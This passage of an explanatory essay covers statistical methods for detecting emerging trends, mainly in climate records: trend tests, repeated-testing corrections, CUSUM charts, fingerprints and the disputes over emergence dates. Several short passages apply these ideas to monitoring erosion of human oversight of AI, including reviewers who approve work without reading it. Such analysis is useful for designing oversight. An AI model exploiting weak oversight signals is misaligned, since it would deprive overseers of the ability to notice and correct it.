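Even in a place with no warming, each year has about a 2.3 percent chance of being more than two standard deviations above average. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such year is about 50 percent. Two in a row are much rarer, occurring in only about 1.5 percent of 30-year records if the years are independent. This is why the ratio must stay above the threshold.

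The requirement is easy to apply to a simulation that runs to 2100, but in a live record, later data could always reverse the latest crossing. One solution is to require only a run of years and work out how long it has to be. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, did this for simulations of a proposed technique that would cool the planet with reflective particles high in the atmosphere. They trained a statistical classifier to identify which of five injection strategies was in use from each year's temperature, rainfall and sea ice. All five strategies had the same global temperature target.

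Because the classifier was tested in each of 35 years, it was likely to do well in at least one by luck. Petchetti and Visioni therefore shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times and recorded the best year's accuracy in each shuffle. They set the threshold at a level that only 20 percent of the shuffles exceeded in any year. They also required accuracy to stay above the threshold for two consecutive years, the shortest run that occurred in no more than 5 percent of shuffles.

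The three classifiers that used all the climate variables identified the strategies from 2043, 2045 and 2049, 8 to 14 years after the simulated start in 2035. A classifier that used only rainfall around the North Pacific's Aleutian Low passed the threshold but never for two years in a row, so Petchetti and Visioni give it no date.

### Looking again every year

Testing a growing record every year creates a similar problem, since each test adds to the overall chance of a false alarm. The statistician Klim McPherson made this point to doctors in 1974, because researchers running clinical trials were tempted to check their results as patients came in. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), he showed that testing ten times without adjusting the threshold raises the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to nearly 20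 percent. Using a stricter threshold of 1.07 percent for each test brings the overall rate back to 5 percent.

The stricter threshold of 1.07 percent requires a slope of about 2.55 standard errors instead of 2, which would lengthen the 49 years in the running example to about 55. This is only a rough guide, because McPherson's figures were for trials rather than trends.

Li and colleagues say their formula avoids the problem because they solve it once, instead of testing each year in turn until a result passes the test. That holds for a study of past data, but a monitor who reruns the test each January is testing each year in turn, so the problem returns.

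McPherson's correction also requires a fixed number of tests, but open-ended monitoring has no set end. One solution is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among an endless series of tests. For example, allowing 2.5 percent for the first test, 1.25 percent for the second and so on, halving each time, keeps the total from exceeding 5 percent. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) combines this kind of division with a requirement that the result be significant more than once.

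Factories have long used a different method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the readings fall short of the baseline average:

D(i) = max(0, D(i − 1) + μ − x(i) − c)

Here x(i) is the latest reading, μ is the baseline average, and c is an allowance that stops small fluctuations from adding up. The total can never go below zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies the chart to changes in the data that AI systems receive. The common settings it gives are an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm when the total passes four.

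Suppose the baseline is 80 and the noise is 4, so that the allowance is 2 and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 16. A reading of 76 adds 2 to the total. If the average drops to 76 and stays there, the total will reach 16 after about eight readings, even if no single reading is unusual.

The user of a CUSUM chart sets the average time between false alarms instead of the error rate of a single test. In an example from the software company SigmaXL, an alarm threshold of 4.77 standard deviations gives an average of one false alarm in about 370 readings, or 31 years of monthly data. The chart then detects a drop of one standard deviation after about 10 readings on average, compared with 44 for a chart that judges each reading separately. These figures assume independent readings, and positive autocorrelation makes false alarms more frequent.

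Hospitals can run such charts on routine records. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, took baseline rates from births in 2001–2004 and monitored births in 2005 for low Apgar scores, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition. They designed the chart to detect a 50 percent rise in the odds of a low score. Whoever sets up a chart has to choose the size of the change in advance, and a chart tuned to a large, sudden change will be slower to react to a gradual one.

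The chart has little advantage for a slow trend. With yearly readings and a σ/b of 30, the decline takes 15 years to exceed the allowance. Ignoring random variation, the chart's total passes 4.77 standard deviations after about 32 years, close to the trend test's 35.

Unlike the trend test, the chart also assumes that the baseline average is known. If the trend test were given that average and the year the trend began, its constant would fall from 3.6 to 2.3 and the time it needs would fall from 35 years to 22. A long record from before the change could therefore shorten that time by at most 13 years.

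### Detecting acceleration

It takes much longer to detect a change in a trend than to detect the trend itself. Suppose the rate of warming changes halfway through a record. The slope of a line fitted to half the years has a standard error 2.8 times that of a line fitted to all of them, and the difference between two such slopes has a standard error 4 times as large. If a trend takes 10 years to detect, a doubling of the trend takes about 25 and a 50 percent increase takes 40. If human oversight of AI were declining at an increasing rate, the decline would be detectable long before the acceleration.

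These figures apply only if the researcher already knows when the change happened. Usually the researcher picks the date from the data, and choosing the date where the change looks largest is a form of repeated testing. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, allowed for that search and for autocorrelation. In most of their analyses of four temperature records, they found no change in the rate of global warming after the 1970s.

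In one of those records, the largest apparent change came in 2012, when the warming rate rose from 0.019 to 0.029 degrees a year. This was a 53 percent increase, but only an increase above 100 percent would have been significant. For a change that began in 2010, Beaulieu and colleagues calculate that the smallest detectable increase was 84 percent in 2024 and will fall to 58 percent by 2030 and 39 percent by 2040. When they deliberately ignored autocorrelation, the same record appeared to show an acceleration in 2012.

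Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), also found no statistically significant acceleration in unadjusted temperatures, even with 2024 included. After they subtracted known natural influences, all five of their records showed acceleration with more than 98 percent confidence. That result depends partly on 2023 and 2024, which were very hot. Without those years, only two of the five adjusted records reached 95 percent confidence in the test for a change of slope.

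Their tests also differ on the shape of the acceleration. In NASA's record, a steadily bending curve gives a current rate of 0.27 degrees per decade, while a line with a single kink gives 0.36. As Foster and Rahmstorf point out, a significant result rules out a constant rate of warming but does not confirm whichever alternative the researcher tested. Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 paper, remained less sure that warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

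Global averages may also hide acceleration that has already begun in some regions, because combining these with regions where warming is steady can delay detection. Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming*, fitted curves to each grid cell's temperatures from 1970 up to a series of cut-off years. The share of cells with at least a 90 percent probability of accelerating warming was 13.6 percent with data to 1990 and 39.7 percent with the most recent data. The earliest strong signals were in certain high-latitude regions.

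The 1990 figure is weak evidence, though, because roughly 10 percent of cells would exceed the 90 percent mark by chance even if warming were not accelerating anywhere. The recent figure of 39.7 percent is far higher, but some of those cells may be false positives. Bugajski and colleagues treat each year's noise as independent, which they acknowledge may be a poor assumption over the oceans, and autocorrelated noise can look like acceleration.

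## Choosing what to measure so that change shows early

The trend and the noise in these formulas depend on what people choose to measure, and a different choice can move the date of detection by decades. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the air high above it. If people had measured both since 1860 with today's instruments, they could have detected the cooling by about 1885 but the warming only after 1950.

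### Modern instruments in 1860

These dates come from a thought experiment in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025). It supposes that scientists in 1860 had accurate temperature measurements and current climate models, and estimates when they could first have detected human influence on the climate. In reality, global monitoring of the upper air began with weather balloons in the 1940s, and satellite measurements were added in the late 1970s.

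No such record exists, so the team used temperatures simulated by nine climate models. They set out their assumptions in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*. Besides the instruments, they assumed that the simulations used reliable histories of greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanic eruptions and the sun's output, and that the models respond realistically and have about the right amount of natural variability. They compared the models with observations and found no error large enough to overturn the result, but they could only check decades with real measurements.

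The cooling appears in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km above the ground. There the human signal was detectable after 25 years of monitoring, even though carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024. With measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone, detection would have taken until 1894, still more than 40 years before Callendar reported that temperatures were rising. In the troposphere, the layer below, the warming emerges only in the second half of the twentieth century, so detecting it takes at least 90 years.

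### From a map to a single number

The team used a fingerprint, a pattern of change that one cause would produce but natural variability would not. *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in detail and applies it to satellite measurements from 1986 to 2022.

They averaged the temperature around each circle of latitude in six layers of the atmosphere, centred at heights from about 3 to 45 km. They then averaged 32 simulations of the recent climate and took the dominant pattern of change as the fingerprint, F. F is positive where the models warm and negative where they cool.

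The next step measures how closely each year's temperatures, T, resemble that pattern:

Z(t) = average over all latitudes and layers of F × T(t)

Warming where F is positive raises Z, as does cooling where F is negative. The calculation reduces each year's map to one number, and the signal is the slope of a straight line through those numbers. Santer and colleagues started with the five years from 1986 to 1990, then added one year at a time until they had 37.

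To estimate the noise, they applied the same fingerprint to 4,050 years of control runs. They cut the resulting series into pieces as long as the observed record, fitted a line to each piece, and took the standard deviation of the slopes. For a 37-year record, this gave 109 slopes produced by natural variability alone. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore a form of trend test that compares a trend with chance trends of the same length. Above a ratio of 3, natural variability is an unlikely explanation. A talk by Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), *On human fingerprints of climate change*, outlines the same comparison for the 1860 experiment, with trends of 5 to 40 years.

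A single event can easily disturb a short record. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo briefly warmed the stratosphere and cooled the troposphere, the reverse of the human fingerprint. This weakened the signal, which took four to five years to recover.

### Why the cooling shows first

The stratosphere has a larger signal than the troposphere. Adding carbon dioxide traps heat in the lower atmosphere, but higher up it mainly radiates heat to space. Between 1986 and 2022, the three highest layers cooled by about 1.8 to 2.2 degrees, while the two tropospheric layers warmed by 0.7 to 0.8. In the simulations, sulphate particles from pollution also hid the tropospheric signal from 1950 to 1974 by blocking sunlight, which helped keep warming there close to zero, but they had almost no effect on the stratosphere.

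The noise is also smaller. In the three highest layers, the observed 37-year trends are more than ten times as large as the trends natural variability typically produces in that time.

The last advantage is that human and natural changes form different patterns there. Carbon dioxide cools each of the high layers at every latitude. Natural variations tend to cool some latitudes while warming others, so averaging Z over the whole map cancels much of their effect. In the troposphere, the human and natural patterns look more alike.

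A simple two-layer example shows how much this matters. Suppose a lower layer warms and an upper layer cools, each by an amount equal to its noise. Each layer alone has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and the temperature difference between them changes by twice as much as either layer. If natural swings usually warm or cool both layers together, with a correlation of 0.5, much of the noise cancels in the difference and its ratio is 2. If the correlation is −0.5, the swings usually warm one layer while cooling the other, which resembles the signal, and the ratio is only about 1.15.

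The satellite results for different sets of layers were:

| Layers in the fingerprint | Signal-to-noise ratio, 1986–2022 |
|---|---|
| Troposphere (two layers) | 4.6 to 6.6 |
| Troposphere and lower stratosphere (three layers) | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| All six layers | 37.3 to 38.7 |
| Middle and upper stratosphere (three layers) | 49.3 |

Adding the middle and upper stratosphere to the three lower layers made the fingerprint about five times more detectable. Under the simple trend formula, that gain would cut the detection time to roughly a third.

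The exact ratios are less certain than the detection itself. The upper layers cool significantly more in the models than in the satellite data, and only one research group supplies maps of those layers, so the ranges in the table don't reflect independent measurements of them. But the detection would be overturned only if the models understated the stratosphere's natural variability more than tenfold, and Santer and colleagues found no sign of such an error.

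### Averaging over more places

An observer who can't switch to a better quantity may still be able to reduce the noise. Averaging over four places with independent noise halves it, which shortens the wait for a significant trend by 37 percent. Neighbouring places share much of their weather, though. If the correlation between every pair of places is ρ, the average over N places has a noise of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

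If the correlation between places (ρ) is 0.5, averaging a hundred of them still leaves 71 percent of the noise in a single place's record and shortens the wait by only 20 percent. Adding distant places usually helps more than adding near ones, because their noise is less correlated.

In the 1860 experiment, global coverage allowed detection nine years earlier than coverage of the northern mid-latitudes alone. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain in a similar thought experiment, which used 16 runs of one model and assumed that modern ozone monitoring began in 1950. Ozone depletion was detectable from about 1963 with northern mid-latitude data and from about 1959 with data for the whole stratosphere.

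Averaging can also hide a change. Policymakers have long followed total column ozone, the amount of ozone in the whole atmosphere above a point on the ground. Ozone can change differently at different heights, and those changes partly cancel in the total. In the simulations, the natural variability of the total between 1950 and 1960 was at least twice the depletion at every latitude. Someone who recorded only the total would have missed a decline that was already detectable in the upper stratosphere.

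### Choosing places with little natural variation

From 1965 to 1979, ozone depletion in the upper stratosphere was strongest between the mid-latitudes and the poles. Yet it emerged earliest in the tropics, in 1957, because ozone there varies so little from year to year. Globally, depletion emerged in about 1959 in the upper stratosphere, 1968 in the middle and 1976 in the lower.

Guan and colleagues trace most of the early damage to carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent widely used by the 1930s. Chemists didn't warn about the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans until 1974, and scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. They looked for the damage only after they had a theory of it, so for a suitable record to exist in 1957, someone would have had to start measuring the right layer without knowing why it mattered.

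### Subtracting known causes of variation

Guan and colleagues also removed the effect of the sun's 11-year cycle on ozone. Leaving it in would have delayed the earliest local emergence from 1957 to 1963, and emergence across the whole stratosphere from 1959 to about 1962. Later emergence dates hardly changed, because a regular cycle distorts a long trend less than a short one.

Weather is harder to subtract than the solar cycle because it doesn't repeat on a schedule. *Toward a New Estimate of "Time of Emergence" of Anthropogenic Warming* (Lehner, Deser and Terray, 2017) used dynamical adjustment, which estimates how much of a month's temperature came from the prevailing winds. It applied the method to observations from North America and Europe from 1920 to 2015.

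To adjust January 2012, for example, they ranked the other 95 Januaries by how closely their maps of air pressure resembled that month's. They drew 50 at random from the 80 most similar and found the weighted combination that best reproduced the January 2012 map. They then applied the same weights to the temperatures of those 50 months, with the long-term warming removed, to get the temperature anomaly that the winds would have produced. They repeated the draw 100 times, averaged the results and subtracted the average from the temperature observed in January 2012.

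Lehner and colleagues counted warming as emerged once the ten-year average stayed at least two standard deviations above the 1920–1949 average. Adjusting for the effect of winds made warming emerge an average of two decades earlier in winter and one decade earlier in summer. In parts of north-central Canada it emerged later, presumably because the winds there had been adding to the warming.

Some of the earlier emergence dates may prove temporary. With the adjustment, the winter signal had emerged by 2010 in nearly all of North America, whereas without it, the signal had not emerged in most of the United States. But in Lehner and colleagues' model runs, those winter results have a more than 10 percent chance of being a false emergence, in which temperatures could fall back below the threshold. Greenhouse gases may also alter the winds, in which case the method subtracts a little of the signal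 along with the noise. Lehner and colleagues consider this effect much weaker than the winds' natural variation outside the tropics.

### Combining variables

Satellites monitor phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that support most ocean food webs, by measuring the colour of the water. Researchers usually convert the colour into an estimate of chlorophyll, the algae's green pigment. *Detection of anthropogenic climate change in satellite records of ocean chlorophyll* compared about a decade of these estimates with much longer series from three ocean models. This and other studies led researchers to expect that detecting a climate-driven trend would take more than 30 years of continuous data.

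In *Global climate-change trends detected in indicators of ocean ecology*, Cael, Bisson and colleagues (2023) studied the ocean's colour itself. They analysed together the light reflected in several wavebands, some of which vary little from year to year. With 20 years of data from one satellite instrument, they found significant trends over 40 percent of the ocean's surface. That percentage comes from their *Author Correction* (2024), which fixed an error in the signal-to-noise calculation and restored three wavebands they had accidentally left out.

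An earlier simulation gave a similar result. *Ocean colour signature of climate change* reports that, under high greenhouse gas emissions, reflected light near a wavelength of 500 nanometres has a significant trend by 2100 over 63 percent of the ocean, compared with 31 percent for chlorophyll. Reflected light varies less than chlorophyll and responds to everything in the water that affects its colour, including algae, dissolved matter and debris. This makes it more sensitive to change, but a change in colour doesn't by itself show how much algae the water contains.

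### Criteria for a useful indicator

In *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, a chapter of the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, Wigley and Barnett recommended judging a quantity by how strongly its predicted signal stands out from the noise, how uncertain the signal and noise are, and whether good enough data exist. They expected detection to take a decade or more.

Few quantities met all the criteria. Temperature had one of the highest signal-to-noise ratios in the simulations, while rainfall and sea-level air pressure had the lowest. Water vapour in the lower atmosphere also had a high ratio, but its records were short and instrument changes had introduced false jumps.

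Wigley and Barnett doubted that stratospheric cooling would be much help, because records above about 20 km were short and poor, and because volcanic eruptions and ozone loss could also change stratospheric temperatures. Satellites later supplied the missing data, although continuous measurements of all six layers begin only in 1986, and two groups' first estimates for the upper layers disagreed markedly.

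Researchers can also use emergence to rank indicators without relying on the exact dates. *Hydrological sentinels and the relative emergence of climate change signals* (2022) compared several measures of river flow in New Zealand to find which emerges first in each place. Average winter flow emerged first over the widest area. The dates were highly uncertain, but the order was still useful for deciding what to monitor.

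### Early signs, important signs and causes

The quantity that changes first may not be the one people care about. The upper stratosphere may show change early, but people and crops are affected by the weather near the ground. Wigley and Barnett warned that the physics of stratospheric cooling is much simpler than that of the warming below, so a model could predict the cooling correctly and still be seriously wrong about the surface. Detecting the cooling would have confirmed that carbon dioxide was changing the atmosphere, but not how much the surface would warm.

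Dynamical adjustment involves a similar compromise. Plants and animals experience the actual temperature, including the part caused by winds, so Lehner and colleagues caution that their earlier dates may not match the emergence that ecosystems experience. The adjusted record is better for detecting climate change, but the unadjusted record is better for estimating when living things will face unfamiliar conditions.

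An early indicator can still help show whether a remedy works. After a sharp cut in emissions, natural variability and the slow response of the oceans could hide the benefit at the surface for years. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* therefore proposes using stratospheric temperature as the first sign that the cuts are taking effect.

Identifying the cause of a change usually requires measuring more than one quantity. Many things can warm the surface, and ozone loss can cool the lower stratosphere, as can carbon dioxide. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that cooling in that layer slowed in the twenty-first century as ozone began to recover, while the layers above kept cooling strongly. Someone measuring only the lower stratosphere might have concluded that the human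 influence was fading.

The full pattern is much harder to explain in any other way. A brighter sun would warm the upper stratosphere as well as the troposphere, and the long control runs never produced decades of warming below and cooling above at all latitudes. Including the troposphere made the change slightly harder to detect, with a ratio of about 38 for all six layers against 49.3 for the highest three alone, but it also provided the contrast with the stratosphere that rules out a brighter sun as the cause.

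For oversight of AI, the best quantities to watch would normally stay steady but change in a distinctive combination as reliance on AI grew. Steadiness alone isn't enough, since reviewers can keep approving work on time without reading it. Growing reliance might, as in Gan and Gan's model, lead reviewers to catch more errors with the AI's help and fewer without it. A month of hard cases would probably lower both the aided and unaided scores, and better training would raise both, so comparing them would cancel some of the shared noise. A better AI would also widen the gap between the scores, so a wider gap would point to a loss of skill only if the unaided score had fallen.

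## Checking how far an emergence date can be trusted

A good choice of indicator allows earlier detection, but the resulting date can still be wrong by decades. Climate scientists have disputed such dates in print and traced some of the errors to their causes. They have also forecast when they would detect greenhouse warming, and those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

### How far apart the models' dates are

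Hawkins and Sutton calculated a separate date for each of their 15 climate models. For three land regions of equal area, they counted how many models reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 in each decade. The dates spanned at least 30 years in every region and up to 60 in some. Most models' dates clustered around one decade in some regions and seasons, but in others the dates were spread fairly evenly or fell into two groups, so the median could fall in a decade when few models reached that ratio.

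Slower warming spreads the models' emergence dates further apart. Suppose one model has noise of 0.5 degrees and another 0.7. If both warm by 0.04 degrees a year, they reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 after 25 and 35 years. At half that rate they take 50 and 70 years, so the gap doubles from 10 years to 20. Hawkins and Sutton compared three emissions scenarios and found that the dates were later and much further apart under the lowest. The same arithmetic applies to human oversight of AI, so the emergence of a more gradual decline can be dated less precisely.

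Even when Hawkins and Sutton stated emergence as an amount of global warming instead of a year, the amount for each region varied widely between models.

A region can also have more than one emergence date, depending on the method of averaging. Averaging temperatures across the region before calculating the date reduces the noise, so it generally gives an earlier date than averaging the dates of individual grid boxes.

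### A dispute over precise dates

Mora, Frazier and colleagues (2013) gave much more exact dates in their Nature paper, *The projected timing of climate departure from recent variability*, which used simulations from 39 models. For each grid cell, they took the highest and lowest annual temperatures between 1860 and 2005 as the bounds of the historical climate. They dated the cell's departure to the year after which all annual temperatures stayed outside those bounds.

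In the paper's example, reproduced on the blog Desdemona Despair, one cell exceeds its historical bounds for three years from 2012, returns within them, and exceeds them again for 11 years after 2023. It exceeds them permanently only after 2036, so its emergence date is 2036.

This rule is stricter than a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. If the noise follows a bell curve, the hottest of 146 years is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and even the coolest future year has to be hotter than that. The global average date was 2047 if emissions kept growing and 2069 if they stabilised. Science News gives 2038 for the tropics under continued growth.

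Hawkins, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertain timing of unprecedented climates*, objected that Mora and colleagues had greatly understated the uncertainty by using the standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation of the 39 models' dates divided by √39, or about 6.2. Dates with a standard deviation of 12.5 years would therefore get a stated uncertainty of only 2 years. According to Ed Hawkins's blog, Climate Lab Book, many tropical cities did get a range of plus or minus 2 years.

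The standard error measures the precision of the average date across 39 simulations. The real climate will follow only one course, as a single simulation does, so its date could fall anywhere in the simulations' spread. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that at any location, the actual date had a more than 85 percent chance of falling outside the stated range. Running enough simulations would shrink the standard error almost to zero without making the real date any more certain.

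They also objected to how Mora and colleagues handled the end of the simulations in 2100. The study assigned the date 2100 to any cell that had not left its historical range by then. Rainfall varies so much that it rarely leaves that range, so nearly every place got a rainfall date of exactly 2100 with no uncertainty, which Climate Lab Book's *Uncertainties in the timing of unprecedented climates* calls "clearly implausible". The study also counted a cell that left its range in 2090 and stayed out for the remaining ten years as a permanent departure, although a cool year in 2105 might have brought it back. Hawkins and colleagues call this pseudo-emergence.

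To measure the effect, they repeated the analysis for moderate emissions with 13 models that ran to 2300. In the median model, 31 percent of the dates, weighted by area, marked temporary departures, and another 10 percent came from cells assigned to 2100. Some departures dated as early as 2050 were also temporary. No model showed permanent emergence everywhere by 2250.

The same study also used 30 runs of one model, which differed only by chance. The standard error of the emergence date was below 6 years everywhere, but across three quarters of the planet, the dates from the middle two thirds of the runs spanned more than 20 years.

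That seems to contradict Hawkins and Sutton's test, in which ten runs of one model gave regional dates with a standard deviation of less than three years. The different definitions of emergence probably explain most of the difference. Hawkins and Sutton dated emergence to when a smooth curve crossed a threshold, and chance variation hardly affects that date. Mora and colleagues required every later year to stay outside the range, so one unusually cool year could move the date by decades.

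### The reply and what survived

In *Mora et al. reply*, Mora, Frazier and Longman (2014) maintained that the findings were conservative and unaltered. Hawkins quoted and answered the reply line by line on Climate Lab Book.

The team replied that its original paper had openly reported a standard error, which readers could convert to a standard deviation by multiplying by √39. It had dated each simulation separately, so the results already included natural variability. The team accepted that a date of 2100 should mean "2100 or later, or not at all". But switching from the mean to the median, which very late dates affect less, moved the global date only from 2069 to 2076 under moderate emissions and from 2047 to 2045 under high emissions.

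They also argued that the uncertainty of the multi-model average was the right one to report, because the average matches the observed climate better than most single models do. This seems the weakest part of the reply. A set of models can match today's climate on average and still be wrong about the feedbacks that will determine future warming, such as changes in clouds. The models also aren't independent, because many share an ocean or atmosphere component. Hawkins cites a study that found the equivalent of about eight independent models. Even if the standard error were the right measure, dividing by √8 instead of √39 would more than double the stated uncertainty.

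The simulations also differed widely despite the stable global median. When the critics extended the 13 simulations to 2300, seven gave a similar or earlier median date, a point made in the reply. Of the other six, one had its median date move from about 2080 to about 2250, and four had theirs move from before 2080 to after 2100.

Power (2014), in *Climate science*, commented on the exchange for Nature as an outside scientist. According to a news report quoted in the comments on Climate Lab Book, Power thought the critics' estimate of the timing was more appropriate but that important conclusions of the original paper remained valid. Neither side disputed that unprecedented temperatures would come to the tropics first. The order of emergence was sound, but the dates were much less precise than the original paper had implied.

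Carbon Brief's *Overconfident predictions risk damaging trust in climate science, prominent scientists warn* reports that the critics also worried that people would lose trust in scientists whose exact dates proved wrong, and that false precision could lead to poor decisions about adaptation. A city that expects a new climate within two years of 2036 might reasonably put off work that it would start immediately if the date could be 2025.

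### When all the models are wrong together

Even the full spread between models reflects only the errors on which they differ. If they all underestimate a trend, the true date can lie outside the range. *The intensification of winter mid-latitude storm tracks in the Southern Hemisphere* (Chemke, Ming and Yuval, 2022) appears to report such a case.

They compared 16 climate models with three reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a weather model. For each model and reanalysis, they calculated the trend in the storms' kinetic energy from 1979 to a series of later years. They counted the change as emerged when the trend exceeded two standard deviations of control-run trends of the same length.

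In the reanalyses, the storms' intensification emerged in the late 1990s or early 2000s. In the models, it emerges around 2050 on average, with a standard deviation of 14 years between models. The dates are about 50 years apart, or 3.5 times that standard deviation. Anyone who had treated the spread between models as the full uncertainty would have almost ruled out the date in the reanalyses.

From 1979 to 2018, the trend in the storms' energy in the reanalyses was almost nine times the models' average, and even the strongest model trend was less than half the weakest one in the reanalyses. By the last decade of that period, the energy had risen about 12 percent above its 1980–1999 level in the reanalyses but only 2 percent in the models. On average, the models don't reach 12 percent until 2080.

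Chemke and colleagues checked whether noise could explain the gap between the models and the reanalyses. Trends over 10, 20 and 30 years varied by about as much in the models as in the reanalyses, so the noise estimate looked sound. Almost 2,000 trends from the control runs suggested that natural variability was also too small to explain the gap. Models supplied with the observed sea surface temperatures produced only slightly stronger trends. The most likely remaining cause is that the models underestimate recent changes in how the westerly winds vary with latitude. These changes affect how fast storms grow.

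The reanalyses could be wrong too, since new satellites and other changes in the observations can introduce false trends. All three show a similar steady rise, which makes a false trend less likely. But they presumably share many of the same observations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent records would be.

The models could be checked this way only because 40 years of reanalyses were available. A forecast of declining human oversight that assumes a rate of skill loss, such as the 8 percent a year in the policy myopia model, could be just as inaccurate, and there is no comparable record to check it against.

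### Slow swings that look like trends

An analyst can also estimate the trend correctly but misjudge how unusual it is. The usual correction for autocorrelation assumes that each value mainly resembles the one before, so the resemblance fades quickly as values get further apart in time. In some natural records it fades very slowly, a pattern statisticians call long-term persistence.

Suppose neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.54. With ordinary autocorrelation, the correlation between years a decade apart is only 0.002. With long-term persistence, it is about 0.27, and it is still about 0.14 between years a century apart. A record with long-term persistence can drift upwards for decades and then back without any outside cause.

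Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, tested how this persistence affects trend detection. They simulated records of 100 to 2,000 values with no trend and applied several tests that should each have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time. At the degree of persistence in the example above, which is within the range observed for many natural records, the ordinary trend test raised a false alarm about half the time. A test that allowed for ordinary autocorrelation did better, but with slightly stronger persistence it still raised false alarms about 25 percent of the time. Using longer records barely reduced the false alarms.

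Cohn and Lins also designed a test that allows for long-term persistence. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent, and in records without persistence it was only slightly worse than the ordinary test at finding real trends. But it is hard to tell whether a record has long-term persistence. A 663-year record of the Nile's flow seems to have it, but many records of American rivers are too short for anyone to tell it from the ordinary kind.

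Cohn and Lins then applied the tests to northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. Every test gave a warming of about 0.005 degrees a year, but the probability of getting such a trend by chance ranged from about 2 in a billion billion billion under the simplest assumption to 7 percent when the test allowed for both kinds of persistence. They concluded that the warming might be natural.

Their result is a good reason to distrust a significance level calculated from one record, but a much weaker reason to doubt the cause of the warming. They fitted a straight line to warming that sped up and slowed down, so their estimate of persistence may include some of the forced change. They also used only one temperature series, and a slow natural swing in that series would not explain why the stratosphere cooled while the air below it warmed.

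As the ozone record from Tateno showed, even ordinary autocorrelation takes years to estimate, although the typical size of the noise becomes clear fairly soon. Weatherhead and colleagues give a rule for how wide the range of detection times will be. If M is the number of months of data and φ the estimated autocorrelation, the limits come from multiplying and dividing the detection time by e^B, where

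B = 4/(3√M) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))

At Tateno φ was 0.32, so with two years of data B is 0.38 and the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Halving B takes four times as much data.

Their figures for ozone near the ground show how a longer record can narrow the range of an estimate. In Iceland, 39 months of measurements gave a detection time of 29 years for a trend of 5 percent per decade, with a range of 18 to 47. At Barrow in Alaska, 270 months of measurements gave an estimate of 42 years, with a range of 36 to 50.

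### Breaks in the record

Long records rarely come from a single undisturbed instrument. Suppose that halfway through a 30-year record, a weather station gets a new thermometer that reads 0.3 degrees higher than the old one. If nobody accounts for the jump, it adds a false trend of 0.015 degrees a year, according to Weatherhead and colleagues' formula for records without autocorrelation. That is almost as large as London's real trend.

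An analyst who knows when the change happened can estimate the size of the jump along with the trend. This removes the false trend but makes the trend estimate less certain. Most of the information about a slow trend comes from comparing early years with late ones. When the size of the jump is unknown, the analyst can't tell how much of that difference is due to the thermometer, and can use only the slopes within each half of the record. Each half's slope has a standard error 2.8 times that of the slope over the whole record, and averaging the two reduces this to 2 times. Detection time is proportional to the standard error to the power of two thirds, so it rises by 59 percent.

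A break in the record increases the uncertainty of the estimated trend most when it comes halfway through. A break a quarter or three quarters of the way through multiplies the trend's standard error by about 1.5. In an example based on ultraviolet measurements in the United States, detecting a rise of 1 percent a year takes 11.9 years without a break, 15.7 years with a break at either of those points, and 18.9 years with a break in the middle.

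Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while shows how large a jump the change of instrument caused in the record, because both measure the same weather. For a 10-year record with a break in the middle and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the trend's standard error is 1.8 times what it would be without a break. If the overlap determines the jump to within a third of the random month-to-month noise, the standard error falls to 1.2 times the no-break value. If it determines the jump only to within the full size of that noise, the standard error is 1.6 times that value.

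This method suits a change that happens once and lasts, but not gradual instrument drift or a volcanic eruption whose effect fades over a few years.

Records of human oversight could have many such breaks, because companies often replace their AI models and may change what counts as an error. Four evenly spaced breaks of unknown size would divide a record into five pieces and make the trend's standard error five times as large, so the trend would take almost three times as long to detect. A team that switched to a harder set of planted errors could have its reviewers work through both sets for a few months. The team may not be able to use an old and a new AI model side by side in the same way if the supplier withdraws the old one on the day the new one arrives.

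### Forecasts of detection and what happened

By 1980, climate scientists were forecasting when greenhouse warming would be detected. Madden and Ramanathan (1980), in *Detecting Climate Change due to Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, compared the warming that climate models predicted with the year-to-year variation in temperature at 60 degrees north. They calculated that the warming should already have been detectable, but it was not. They suggested that the oceans might be delaying it by more than a decade, or that something else was cooling the surface. Allowing for such delays and for errors in the models, they estimated that detection might come as late as 2000. They also recommended looking at several variables at once, since an unrecognised cooling influence could hide the warming in any one of them.

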